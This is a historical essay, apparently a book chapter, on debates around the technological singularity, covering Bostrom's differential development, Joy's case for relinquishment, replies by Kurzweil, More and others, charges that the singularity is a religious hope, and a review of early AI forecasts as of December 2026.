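Bostrom generalized the idea of building AI first in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He recommended differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, a government might fund vaccines and sensors that detect germs, and restrict research that makes germs deadlier. People are safer if the defence comes first, even if both kinds of technology eventually arrive.

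Bostrom applied this to superintelligence and nanotechnology. He thought that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. If superintelligence came first, it could help them develop defences against nanotechnology, whereas developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Suppose each technology carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers, and its chance of doing so is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 70 per cent. But a hurried superintelligence may be less safe. If haste raises its risk from 30 to more than 51 per cent, letting nanotechnology come first would have been safer. And if nanotechnology was never going to arrive first, haste brings no benefit.

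Bostrom's principle can therefore support either speeding up research or slowing work on AI's abilities while researchers learn to control them. Applying it requires telling protective research from dangerous research, which is easier with vaccines than with AI.

### Joy's case for giving up the research

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his worries to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people coming to rely so heavily on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues later described a similar loss of control. Joy was impressed by the passage, then learned that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people, had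 written it. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but felt he had to answer the reasoning.

His own argument concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but if a device and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be nearly 17 million devices after a day. A laboratory accident could therefore do as much harm as a deliberate attack.

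Joy also feared "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs rare materials and large factories, which other states can watch. He expected the new technologies to need little more than information, so individuals and small groups could use them. Companies were developing them for profit, which gave many people a reason to spread them.

Joy considered two other ways to avoid the dangers. People might settle in space, but most would stay behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. People might also build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the Earth. Joy thought that such a system might attack the living things it was meant to protect, as the human immune system sometimes does. The only option he saw left was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

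Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The government had realized that these weapons were hard to invent but that terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily. The precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the United States still had nuclear weapons and was giving up something that would mainly have helped weaker enemies. A country that leads in AI would be giving up an advantage, though it might still do so if its leaders believed that rivals would soon steal or copy whatever it built.

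Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to verify. Inspectors can measure the radioactivity that nuclear tests release, but dangerous genetic research may look much like medicine. He thought inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Scientists would also have to take an oath like the one doctors take and report colleagues who broke it.

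### Banning a field or banning a design

*Wired* printed about ten pages of letters on Joy's essay from 85 readers. According to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to the Extropians list, most were favourable, which disappointed the message's writer.

One letter came from Kurzweil, who agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed about how much to ban. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that nobody could close down nanotechnology because it was the result of a trend towards smaller parts in every kind of technology, not a single project. He argued that a broad ban would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

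Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, in which people give up particular designs within a field, such as machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Engineers could also use a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle in which each machine must get its copying instructions from a central computer, so its operators can stop it from multiplying. Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. He estimated that the harm from viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, because people had developed defences.

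Joy gives his best answer in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, from the same year, where he tells Walker that attackers have the advantage because defence has to be perfect. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks and people release 100 different viruses, the chance that at least one gets through is 63 per cent. People can usually repair the damage from a computer virus, but a single engineered plague might kill a large part of humanity.

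Kurzweil had anticipated this, and expected people to work much harder against threats that could kill them. A defence that stopped 99.99 per cent of attacks would reduce the chance of a failure to about 1 per cent. Such a defence is worth building, but nobody knew in 2000 whether it was possible, and Joy thought it was impossible. Kurzweil's warning about terrorists also did not address Joy's main fear, that an ordinary business venture would have a disastrous result nobody had foreseen.

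Vinge liked the question of "granularity", and in a letter to *Wired* he warned against bans that people could enforce only by using the forbidden technology. For example, a government that used powerful AI to enforce a ban on powerful AI would gain a monopoly on it.

Joy and Kurzweil later moved closer. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* reports that in October 2005 they jointly criticized scientists for publishing the genome of the deadly 1918 flu virus. They called for international agreements to limit such publications, a narrow form of Joy's proposal, and for a large programme to develop defences, which Kurzweil had wanted.

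### More's case for going faster

Max More objected to relinquishment on practical and moral grounds in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (Extropy Institute, 2000), his reply to Joy. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered great benefits and military power. They had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those were terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought that if responsible people alone gave the technologies up, they would disarm themselves and leave them to the least responsible. More therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences. He also hoped that people would gradually merge with their machines, so that no separate, hostile group of machines would arise.

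This remedy works only if open societies can stay ahead. Joy had pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. Scientists in an open society publish their results, and companies sell products that others can take apart. Faster research may therefore give the society's enemies the same knowledge sooner. Joy thought an arms race was perhaps the greatest risk, because it would be hard to end.

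More objected on moral grounds that people would die because of the delay. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, and thought that future people would be horrified by how calmly his own generation accepted it. In 2000 a little over 50 million people died, which was less than 1 per cent of everyone alive. Even if new technology could have saved all of them, a year's delay would have been worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This comparison counts only people already living, and extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

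More could accept the arithmetic and still disagree. He thought a global ban had almost no chance of working, so it would not offset the deaths by reducing risk. He also held that survival was not enough. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might not be the most ethical choice for people who value knowledge and progress.

### Whether society would apply the brakes

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher, thought that Joy had overlooked how often people slow technology down without any grand plan. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Protests, regulation, treaties and frightened neighbours then drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. In their longer reply, Brown and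 Duguid noted that experts in 1974 still expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running by then. Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize contaminated other crops.

They also questioned Joy's picture of runaway copying, because anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A foreign seaweed was spreading across the sea floor off France and California because nothing there ate it, but the artificial replicators of 2000 worked only in carefully controlled conditions. A virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. People can often change the conditions, as they did by washing their hands and closing off sources of infection.

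Brown and Duguid added that exaggerated fears do harm. In the late eighteenth century Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, and his argument helped justify cruel treatment of the poor. Brown and Duguid worried that exaggerating new threats might similarly make civil liberties seem like a luxury.

Joy's best answer concerns speed. He told Walker that technology was evolving about a thousand times as fast as culture, so laws and institutions could not keep up. The number is rhetorical, but the difference in speed matters. Society slowed nuclear power over several decades, and its opponents could see the plants and knew about the accidents, but Joy feared that the decisive step towards self-copying machines could come suddenly and in a small laboratory.

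The history of nuclear power also gives Joy some support. People slowed nuclear power down because they took warnings seriously and organized, which is what he was asking his readers to do. Brown and Duguid came close to saying this. They thought Malthus's warning had helped to prevent the future he predicted, and they were grateful to Joy for giving a warning too.

Their confidence that human-level AI was far off has held up less well. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language ability or common sense of a five-year-old. At a conference in 2000, experts in humanoid robots rated the possibility that robots would displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. Computers now converse fluently and do much of programmers' work, so people can no longer rely on the problem's difficulty to slow AI down.

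### Two states racing

In 1998, Vinge warned of an arms race between two states, each trying to build superintelligence first. Convinced that whoever succeeded first would win for good, they would spy on each other and take enormous risks in the final hours. Vinge agreed with Sandberg that even a nuclear war would probably have little effect on the long-term progress of technology, but he counted this race among the few developments that could be truly deadly.

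Yudkowsky's premises lead to this scenario if the threat is a hostile state instead of nanotechnology. Each side sees the other's success as the disaster it must prevent, so a safety check that takes a week seems like too long a delay.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) returned to the combination of an arms race and an intelligence explosion, and in 2013 they modeled it mathematically with Bostrom. In the model, teams can go faster by taking less care, but a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. They found that the danger rises with the number of teams. It can also rise when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see how much care it must give up to take the lead. Vinge's spies might therefore make both states less safe.

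### What happened to the two answers

Nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines that Yudkowsky and Joy feared. Yudkowsky's deadline of 2010 has passed, and so has 2015, when Drexler expected nanotechnology. AI came first, without an emergency programme to build it before nanotechnology. The most urgent premise of the *Plan* was therefore wrong, and in Bostrom's terms this is the case in which haste would have brought no benefit.

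The argument for building first is still made, but the race is now against other AI developers rather than nanotechnology. Some AI companies hold that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be among the leaders. Governments reason in a similar way, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China partly to keep its lead. But an AI company that pulls ahead gives its rivals a reason to speed up, whereas Yudkowsky's work on AI would not have made nanotechnologists hurry.

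Relinquishment has worked best where people had little to give up. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and they might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards such organisms and gave up the goal. This is the fine-grained restraint that Kurzweil recommended. But mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away, and no company depended on them for its income.

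AI offers much larger rewards, and restraint has been harder to achieve. In March 2023 an open letter asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies carried on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

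This proposal is much narrower than Joy's. It would not end research into robotics or medicine, or even most work on AI. People would give up less by obeying it, but officials would find it hard to apply, because nobody knows in advance which system will be superintelligent. Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had planned to move his project abroad to escape such a law, now supports a ban as well. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares call for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, backed by force if necessary.

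A single company could also delay on its own, but this might gain little time for everyone else. If one of three equally advanced companies puts off training its next model for two months while the other two carry on, the first dangerous model may arrive no later than it would have otherwise.

In that case, More would be right that one group cannot stop a technology by holding back. But the delay could still be worthwhile if the company used the time to make its own model safer and shared what it learned with the others.

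A delay across the whole industry would probably require governments. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from 2026, describes the United States and China acting together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A scenario can include cooperation between two governments whether or not it is likely, so it is not evidence that they would cooperate. Real governments would have to solve the problem Joy described in 2000 of checking that companies and laboratories have stopped dangerous work when much of it looks like ordinary research.

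## The charge that the singularity was a religious hope

People who wanted to build a superintelligence first and people who wanted to give up the research both thought such a machine was possible. Many other critics dismissed the idea as religion in technical language. They saw in it the familiar promise that a higher power would soon arrive, defeat death and transform the world.

This criticism usually runs three claims together:

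- The Singularity has the form of a religious prophecy.
- People believe in it because they want it to happen.
- It is therefore not going to happen.

The conclusion does not follow from either of the other claims. A forecast can sound like a prophecy and still be right. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning that a single bomb might destroy a whole port. The warning resembled a prophecy of fire from heaven, and six years later atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

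A belief that comes from wishful thinking is poor evidence, but it may still be true. If you give the Singularity a 20 per cent chance, and then learn that a friend is convinced of it but would be just as convinced if it weren't coming, you have learned nothing about whether it is coming. Your estimate should stay at 20 per cent rather than fall to zero.

The comparison with religion justifies some caution. Prophets have announced the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so a forecast that appeals to people for the same reasons needs better evidence than an ordinary one. A date that falls within the forecaster's lifetime also deserves suspicion.

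### Doubts inside the movement

Several of the commentators of 1998 compared the singularity to a religious hope. Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes for a higher state of being, which people had once pursued through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. Some now pursued it through knowledge and skill, an approach he called "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He thought these hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society.

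Brin then said he too believed in a coming singularity, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that civilization would need a rapid growth in wisdom to survive. His argument shows that humanity needs something like a singularity, but not that it will get one.

Max More thought the idea of the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". Millenarians expect a sudden, perfect age, originally the thousand-year reign of Christ. More concluded that an idea this attractive needed critical examination, and he argued for a gradual surge instead.

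Broderick regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to the year 2000, around which superstitious people expected great events. He asked whether hope in the Singularity was any better than a cargo cult, in which Pacific islanders built imitation airstrips to bring back the aircraft that had once delivered goods. Broderick (2012) later traced part of the idea to magazines rather than scripture. In 1952 the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein published a graph of human achievement with four possible continuations, two of which slowed down.

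Vinge was the most candid about his own motives. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". His warning to Yudkowsky about pairing "good" with "inevitable" also applied to himself, because he felt great sympathy with Yudkowsky's case and thought this should make him careful. He added that sometimes both claims are true, and that people should compare events with their forecasts. He had himself proposed such a test, which was to watch how programmers would build very large systems. Someone who cared only about protecting a faith would have had little reason to propose one.

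### The reply that the event is natural

Yudkowsky answered the charge as early as December 1996, in an Extropian thread titled "Singularity-worship". He had written that "the Powers", meaning superhuman minds, would be ethical. He admitted that this sounded like faith, but said he had based it on 20 kilobytes of thinking about goals and minds. He explained some of that thinking, then asked, "Is this statement now sufficiently atheist for you?"

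The charge of worship was unfair, because he did have an argument. It was an early version of the argument that intelligence leads to good values, which he later gave up. But calling it religious would not have helped anyone find the mistake.

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky made it part of the definition that the Singularity is a "natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He explained that people use technology by pressing a button and magic by chanting a spell, and that the Singularity was "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He called something destiny if it was bound to happen whatever anyone did. Religious people could join the movement as long as they kept their beliefs out of the engineering, but anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should use the name "Armageddonist". He meant to enforce this strictly because he expected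 "a lot of loonies" once the movement went public.

Yudkowsky's own language did not always fit the rule. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he called the runaway growth of intelligence the "Techno-Rapture" and the "Final Dawn". He also wrote that the Singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us", which comes close to calling it destiny, although he allowed that some species destroy themselves first. Apotheosis, his name for the future he hoped for, means becoming a god, and the *Principles* described it as "life without bound, without end". He wrote in the same document that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye because he was working to end all such suffering permanently, and that this had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country.

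The engineering reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Singularity requires a miracle, but it does not address the claim that belief in the Singularity gave Yudkowsky much of what a religion gives its followers, including a purpose, relief from guilt and the hope of endless life. Even if that claim is true, the belief could also be a reasonable forecast about machines.

Wishful thinking also explains only some of what these writers believed. It could explain Apotheosis, but hardly Vinge's fear of extinction or Bostrom's giant calculator. Religious prophecies contain terrors too, but they usually promise that believers will be saved, which Vinge and Bostrom did not.

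### Lanier and the "rapture of the nerds"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, made the best-known early attack from outside the movement. In *One Half of a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in September 2000, he objected to what he called "cybernetic totalism", the dogma that patterns of information are the best way to understand all of reality, including people. He suggested that it might transform human life more than any earlier religion or political system, partly because it was so pleasing to the mind.

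Lanier listed five beliefs he thought a person had to hold before accepting the "new eschatology", or doctrine of the last things. One was that subjective experience either does not exist or does not matter. He also questioned whether software was improving as hardware was, much as Vinge had in his Counterpoint to Moore's law. Lanier ended by comparing the totalists with Marxists, who had claimed to have the one complete path to understanding life and had treated history as predetermined.

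Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* that he agreed with Lanier about subjective experience. This weakens Lanier's case, because Kurzweil rejected one of the five supposedly necessary beliefs and still expected the Singularity. An editor at the Foresight Institute replied less politely in *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, summing up Lanier's essay as "I am right and virtuous, and you are all evil and deluded." He recalled that Lanier had once told him his extropianism was "contaminated by compassion and humility".

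Lanier's point about history is stronger than the editor allowed. If people think the future is fixed, they may stop asking whether they want it, and this can do harm even if the predicted event never comes. But the criticism applies to people who called the Singularity inevitable, and applies less to those who were trying to prevent a disaster.

The most popular version of the charge is a joke that calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Some Protestants expect a Rapture in which Christ will take believers up to heaven before the world's final troubles. SF Encyclopedia quotes a character who uses the phrase in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In the novel the nerds turn out to be right, and their uploaded minds are conscious. The novelist Cory Doctorow helped spread the joke in a 2007 Locus column, where he credited MacLeod and called the Singularity a "progressive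 apocalypse".

Doctorow described Vinge's Singularity as the point when people can upload their minds into software. But uploading was not among Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, and he thought the Singularity might lead to human extinction. The joke therefore fits people who hoped to become immortal better than it fits Vinge's argument.

### Stross's case against the Singularity

The British novelist Charles Stross wrote about the Singularity in *Accelerando* (2005), and readers often took him for a believer. In 2011 he corrected them in *Three arguments against the singularity*, which he summarized as "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He argued against superintelligent AI, mind uploading, and the idea that we already live in a computer simulation, though he admitted that he could not prove any of them impossible.

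Stross thought superintelligent AI unlikely because he thought human-equivalent AI unlikely. He argued that human intelligence evolved to help a body survive, and that it comes with laziness, unstable emotions and motives of its own. People who pay for a machine want it to work, he reasoned, and don't want a self-driving car that argues about where to go. He predicted machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He also expected ethical obstacles, since switching off a conscious program might be murder, and governments might restrict such research as they restrict work on human embryos.

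One reader answered that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build an independent AI tomorrow if they could. Stross repeated his doubts in *dude you broke the future* (2018), writing that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion". He expected tools beyond human comprehension that were no more like human minds than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. But a 737 flies much faster and farther than a seagull, and Vinge's argument requires only that machines outperform people, whether or not they resemble human minds.

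About a week after the 2011 essay, Stross traced the movement's ideas to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian who wanted people to use science to raise the dead. Readers on Less Wrong discussed this in *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was a vegetarian. Another compared tracing an idea to religious roots with tracing human beings to apes. An idea's religious origins matter if people still rely on a premise that only the religion supported, but Stross did not identify such a premise.

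The same readers discussed an abstract by Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, who argued that belief in the Singularity was fideism, the view that faith can reach truth without the support of reason. One reader replied that Singularitarians think they need evidence and have it, so if the evidence is bad, they are mistaken but not fideists.

### Szabo and the limits of growth

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who did early work on digital money, called the Singularity "basically a religious idea" in a blog post, but most of his case was about physics and economics. He argued that seemingly exponential growth eventually levels off into an S-shaped curve. Computing needs particles, and because nothing travels faster than light, the number of particles people can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Anything that keeps doubling must eventually outgrow that supply.

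This shows that growth must slow down, but the timing is what matters. In Sandberg's equation for an S-curve, the percentage rate of growth falls as the curve nears its ceiling. If the ceiling is a hundred times the human level, the rate will have fallen by only 1 per cent when machines reach the human level. If the ceiling is just 10 per cent above that level, it will have fallen by 91 per cent.

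One of Szabo's readers pointed to the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. From a laptop's 10¹¹ operations a second, computer speeds could double about 130 times before reaching that limit. Engineers may meet practical limits much sooner, but physics gives no reason to expect a ceiling near the human level.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Kurzweil already knows every apparent exponential levels off into an S-curve, or something like it. Aaronson's own doubt is different. He sees human progress as a few fragile victories against malice, stupidity and greed, and fears that people may destroy themselves before reaching a singularity.

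Szabo also expected specialized programs to beat any general intelligence in the market, just as specialized workers outproduce people who do everything for themselves. This prediction has held up less well. Specialized programs still play the best chess, but companies now use the same general-purpose language models to translate, write software and answer legal questions.

### Wishes and dates

The early writers gave readers some reason to distrust their dates. Yudkowsky had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", although he explained that this was a target and not a prediction. In the *Principles* he argued against delay partly because all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to live until Apotheosis. That is a good reason to want the Singularity soon, but it isn't evidence about when it will happen.

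Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology shortly before their own likely deaths. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 dated predictions about AI and did not find it, but they found that more than a third of forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Such a date is close enough to seem important but too far away to be checked soon. The bias may therefore come less from fear of death than from a wish to be interesting without being proved wrong.

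People's motives for believing in the Singularity do not show how likely it is. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, Nielsen (2011) instead gives a probability to each step of the argument and multiplies them. He thinks a reasonable person could put the chance of human-level AI anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent, but that an estimate of 1 per cent would require an understanding of human thought that nobody yet had. Three steps at 90 per cent each give about 73 per cent, while three at 10 per cent give a tenth of 1 per cent. A sceptic can therefore reach a very low figure without accusing anyone of religious faith.

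### What scholars have made of the likeness

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison in his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that Moravec, Kurzweil and others followed the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. They felt alienated from the present world, expected a new one, and hoped to enter it in purified bodies. In *There and Back Again*, he argued that science fiction helps make such hopes seem normal, and gave Stross's *Accelerando* as an example. Stross had not meant to convert anyone, but the emails he received from readers lend Geraci's argument some support.

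James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, examined millennialism in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Some Christians expect Christ to set the world right after a catastrophe, while others expect people to build a better world before he returns. Hughes found secular versions of both hopes in how people think about technology. He warned that they can make people too optimistic, too pessimistic or too passive. He treated these as biases to correct when studying real dangers, not as reasons to dismiss those dangers.

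The historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier offers a different comparison. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three pictures of the posthuman future, each with its own liberal idea of how history moves:

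- In the Promethean picture, individuals use technology to gain unlimited freedom over themselves.
- In the spontaneous picture, the future emerges from markets, which organize knowledge that no single person has.
- In the scalar picture, people rationally add up individual interests over the very long term.

She connects all three with the crisis and remaking of liberalism after the Second World War.

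The early texts support much of Taillandier's reading. Chislenko said in the 1998 discussion that his ideal later world would be a "free-market Society of Mind". Yudkowsky modelled the word "Singularitarian" on "libertarian", and traced the movement through anarcho-capitalism to libertarian science fiction. Bostrom's concern for the whole future of humanity is close to the scalar picture. Taillandier's reading also explains why these writers cared so much about choice, competition and adding up benefits, which a comparison with the Book of Revelation does not. Like the religious reading, it explains where the pictures came from but not whether any of them is accurate.

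### The recent critics

In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres widened the charge to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. An article from Black Belt News Network quotes their claim that these ideologies drive the race to build human-level AI and have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. In the same article, Stross says TESCREAL is what happens when bright former Christians interested in technology "reinvent religion".

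The link with eugenics has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the argument in 2023. They complained that it treated separate movements as a single conspiracy and left out the many socialists and other left-wing thinkers who had hoped to improve people through technology.

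The grouping also hides the disagreement that matters most for policy. Some people in these movements run AI companies, while others, including Yudkowsky, want a treaty to stop superintelligence. Gebru and Torres can reply that both sides have made the technology seem overwhelmingly important, which attracts money and talent. This is a serious point about the movements' influence, but it would hold whether or not superintelligence was possible.

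The science writer Adam Becker made a similar case in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that visions of technological salvation let rich men present the growth of their businesses as a moral duty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) questions Kurzweil's record as a forecaster. In 2010 Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent estimates were much lower. He has repeatedly predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that merging with machines will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045. A poor record is a much better reason to doubt these dates than their resemblance to prophecy.

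Lanier had already argued that people who believe they are helping an AI may really be enriching whoever owns the computers, much as people who built pyramids for a god were serving an elite. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises the coming of superintelligence. But companies can also profit when warnings about AI are dismissed as religious. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, compared people who warned about AI risk to a millenarian cult and argued that the companies should be free to build AI as fast as they could.

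## What the early writers failed to foresee

By December 2026, enough of the forecast dates had passed for people to judge the early forecasts by results instead of by their authors' motives. Enthusiasts and critics both made large mistakes. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive in the twentieth century. At the other extreme, Hanson wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that the odds of human-level AI would not reach even until about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years.

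| Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ends | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open for four more years |
| Vinge, 1993: automation takes over higher and higher jobs | Right for programming and much office work; no clear sign yet of lasting mass unemployment |
| Vinge, 1998: if the Singularity is coming, builders of very large systems turn to biological methods | They did |
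| Benford, 1998: most people are barely aware of the change | Wrong so far, since more than a billion people use AI |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his own team's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
| Hanson: human-level AI around 2150 | Not yet due, but much less likely than it once seemed |

### The dates

Vinge named exact years because Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years. Even so, his paper gave two deadlines. In the abstract he promised the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023, while in the text he allowed until 2030. In his 2003 notes he called the longer window reasonable, and Vinge (2010) kept to it when friends asked whether the Singularity was on schedule. The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026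 suggests that he may turn out to be right.

Hanson had personal reasons for caution. As a physics student in 1983 he read about impressive AI demonstrations, left his course for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He came to think that such demonstrations appear every decade and that people are bad at judging how far AI still has to go. Later he asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their fields had covered in twenty years. A field that covers 5 to 10 per cent in that time needs 200 to 400 years for the whole distance, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he therefore expected half of these fields to take that long.

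Hanson's method of extrapolating from past progress assumes a steady pace. It also relies on researchers to judge how much remains to be done, which Hanson thought people do badly. Two specialists estimated that language processing had come 20 per cent of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, which implies a century from start to finish. Within about ten years of that estimate, language models could do most written tasks people gave them.

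Hanson also proposed watching the share of the world's pay that goes to AI, which he said was tiny and rising very slowly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. A year's revenue at that rate is still less than 0.1 per cent of world output, but AI's share is no longer rising slowly.

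Aaronson recalls in *On being wrong about AI* that most AI experts, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee how far neural networks would go after 2012. He counts Kurzweil among the few who did foresee it, but Kurzweil dated his other predictions so precisely that Aaronson doubted he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that should have led him to the right answer.

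### Vinge's signs of approach

Vinge expected automation to take over drudgery first and then increasingly skilled work, leaving productive jobs to an ever smaller elite. AI did reach skilled work, but without first taking over many less skilled jobs. Language models were writing programs and drafting contracts before robots could reliably clean a house.

His sign about biological methods has done better, since neural networks began to take over within the fifteen years he had allowed. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) also explained why programmers would change their methods. He sorted software into three kinds:

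- Programs that someone can mathematically prove correct.
- Projects that engineers can specify and build step by step.
- "Mongo Projects", very large ones that customers cannot specify although they are sure they will recognize success.

Vinge expected programmers to approach very large systems through something like evolution, embryology or teaching. A chatbot is a good example of one of these "Mongo Projects". Nobody can write down rules for a helpful answer to every question, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and developers train models on those preferences. Vinge also predicted that such software would waste enormous amounts of computing power in ways hard to trace.

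Vernor Vinge was half right about how the decisive moment would look. In 1993 he imagined astonished researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Training a neural network does consist of adjusting parameters, often billions of them, and the resulting abilities have often surprised developers. But the earlier models were not catatonic; companies sold them, and each new one was usually a better version of something people already used.

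Vinge long held that the transition could be sudden. Gizmodo quotes a 2008 essay of his in which one experiment "finally gets things right" and transforms the world within hours. He based this partly on Slammer, a computer worm that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. Slammer shows how fast a finished program can copy itself onto existing machines. It did not become more capable as it spread, so it is poor evidence that a mind could improve itself at that speed.

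### Training instead of design

The largest mistake concerned how people would build capable AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky expected programmers to write a mind by hand, with "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding". He denied that a few simple principles would be enough, even with a lot of hardware or knowledge. His best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and found new strategies in fields from games to chip design. In 1998 he wrote that he would have put the chance of a Singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat ran it.

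Modern systems come much closer to the recipe he rejected. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers and show it a passage of human writing with the next word hidden. The network predicts the word, and a program adjusts each number slightly to make the right word more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming and something of how people argue. Developers then train it further on people's ratings and on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

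Yudkowsky's plan to begin with tools for programmers has held up better. He called source code the "ancestral savannah" of machine intelligence. Programming did become one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI changed, partly because a computer can test whether a program runs.

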